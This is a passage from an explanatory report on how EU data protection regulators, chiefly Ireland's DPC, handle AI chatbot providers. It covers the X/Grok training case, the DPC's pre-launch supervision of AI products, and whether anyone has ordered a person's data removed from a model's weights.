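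Regulators outside Ireland can still handle cases that affect people only in their own country, take urgent temporary measures under Article 66, or act if the lead authority declines a case. The Garante could therefore block a chatbot for a short time in an emergency, much as it did in 2023, but the Irish regulator would normally have to issue any fine against OpenAI. Under the same rule, noyb's complaints about false answers, filed in Austria and Norway, are now with the Irish regulator.

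### X and the training of Grok

The DPC can also act quickly when it chooses to. In 2024 X turned on a setting by default that let it use Europeans' posts to train Grok. The consumer organisations Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo complained that X had not explained this properly and was collecting more data than it needed. According to the lawyers Kelly and O'Shea, the DPC asked the Irish High Court in August for an urgent order under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, which lets a court suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data. The DPC said no lead authority had done this before.

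X agreed to suspend the processing before the court ruled. The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X over its Grok AI bot* reported that the DPC ended the proceedings in September after X made that commitment permanent. X also deleted the data it had already used for training, according to Pinsent Masons.

X's commitment covered only public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so it did not rule out later training. Deleting those posts would not by itself have changed the trained model. The case therefore protected Europeans against further use of that data, and the High Court never had to decide whether X's training was lawful.

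The Data Protection Commission (2025) returned to that question on 11 April 2025, when it opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. It is examining whether the training was lawful and whether X informed people properly. At the end of 2025 the DPC was still gathering information, and no decision had become public by early December 2026. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) opened a separate inquiry into sexualised images that people had apparently generated with Grok and published on X without the consent of those shown, including children.

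The procedure matters a great deal. X stopped within weeks when a judge might have ordered it to, while the ordinary inquiry has lasted more than a year and a half.

### Fixing products before launch

Much of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) work on AI happens before any complaint. Its supervision team talks to companies while they are still developing a product, and it works separately from the staff who handle complaints and inquiries, as Privacy Laws & Business' *New responsibilities increase DPA workloads* notes. The aim is to find serious risks before a product reaches Europeans. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers the team's work on AI from 2021 to 2025 and describes this approach as voluntary.

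In those five years the team dealt with about 180 AI products and services. The Data Protection Commission (2026) names Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, X and DeepSeek among the companies involved, and says it secured significant improvements in their legal bases, the information they give people, the amount of data they use and the protection of children. By May 2026, AI made up 25% of the Commission's contacts with companies, and 79% of those AI contacts concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

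Poor information for the public was a problem in 72% of the supervision team's decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The DPC told companies that they have to inform people before using their data and cannot make up for it afterwards. It also criticised notices that are hard to find or that sit in features people do not use. That criticism fits Ilse's situation well, since she has never opened ChatGPT and would not see a notice inside it.

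This approach can protect far more people than a complaint. If the DPC persuades a company to leave private messages out of a training set, as it announced on 4 December 2026, nobody has to ask the company to delete them from it later. The changes Meta made before training on public posts also came from contact with the DPC.

But most of the contacts ended in recommendations, which a company does not have to follow. Ilse also has no part in these contacts. She cannot submit evidence, see the company's promises in full or appeal if the DPC accepts too little. Supervision therefore does not replace her complaint, although a company that ignored the DPC's advice would find it harder to defend itself against a complaint.

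### Has anyone ordered a provider to remove a person from a model?

No European regulator or court is publicly known to have ordered a chatbot provider to remove one person's data from a model's weights. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes a "near-total absence of formal enforcement" against AI companies generally, and cites Italy's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as an exception.

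None of the closest cases produced an order under data protection law to remove one person's data from a model. X deleted a training set, but by agreement, and the data came from many people. OpenAI's promise to the person who complained in the Netherlands covered only future training. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics found that the texts were in the model, but it was applying copyright law.

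An order to delete a whole model is at least workable. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. But Everalbum was a small company with a narrow product, and the order did not require it to remove one person's data from a model that stayed in use.

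noyb's complaint for Holmen is the best candidate for a first decision, because it asks for a change to the model as well as to its answers. The DPC could uphold the complaint without ordering that change. If OpenAI shows that ChatGPT no longer tells the story, the DPC might find that the company broke the accuracy principle in the past and issue a reprimand, as it did in most of its individual decisions in 2025. Holmen would then have won, but the ruling would leave open whether the GDPR can require a provider to alter the weights.
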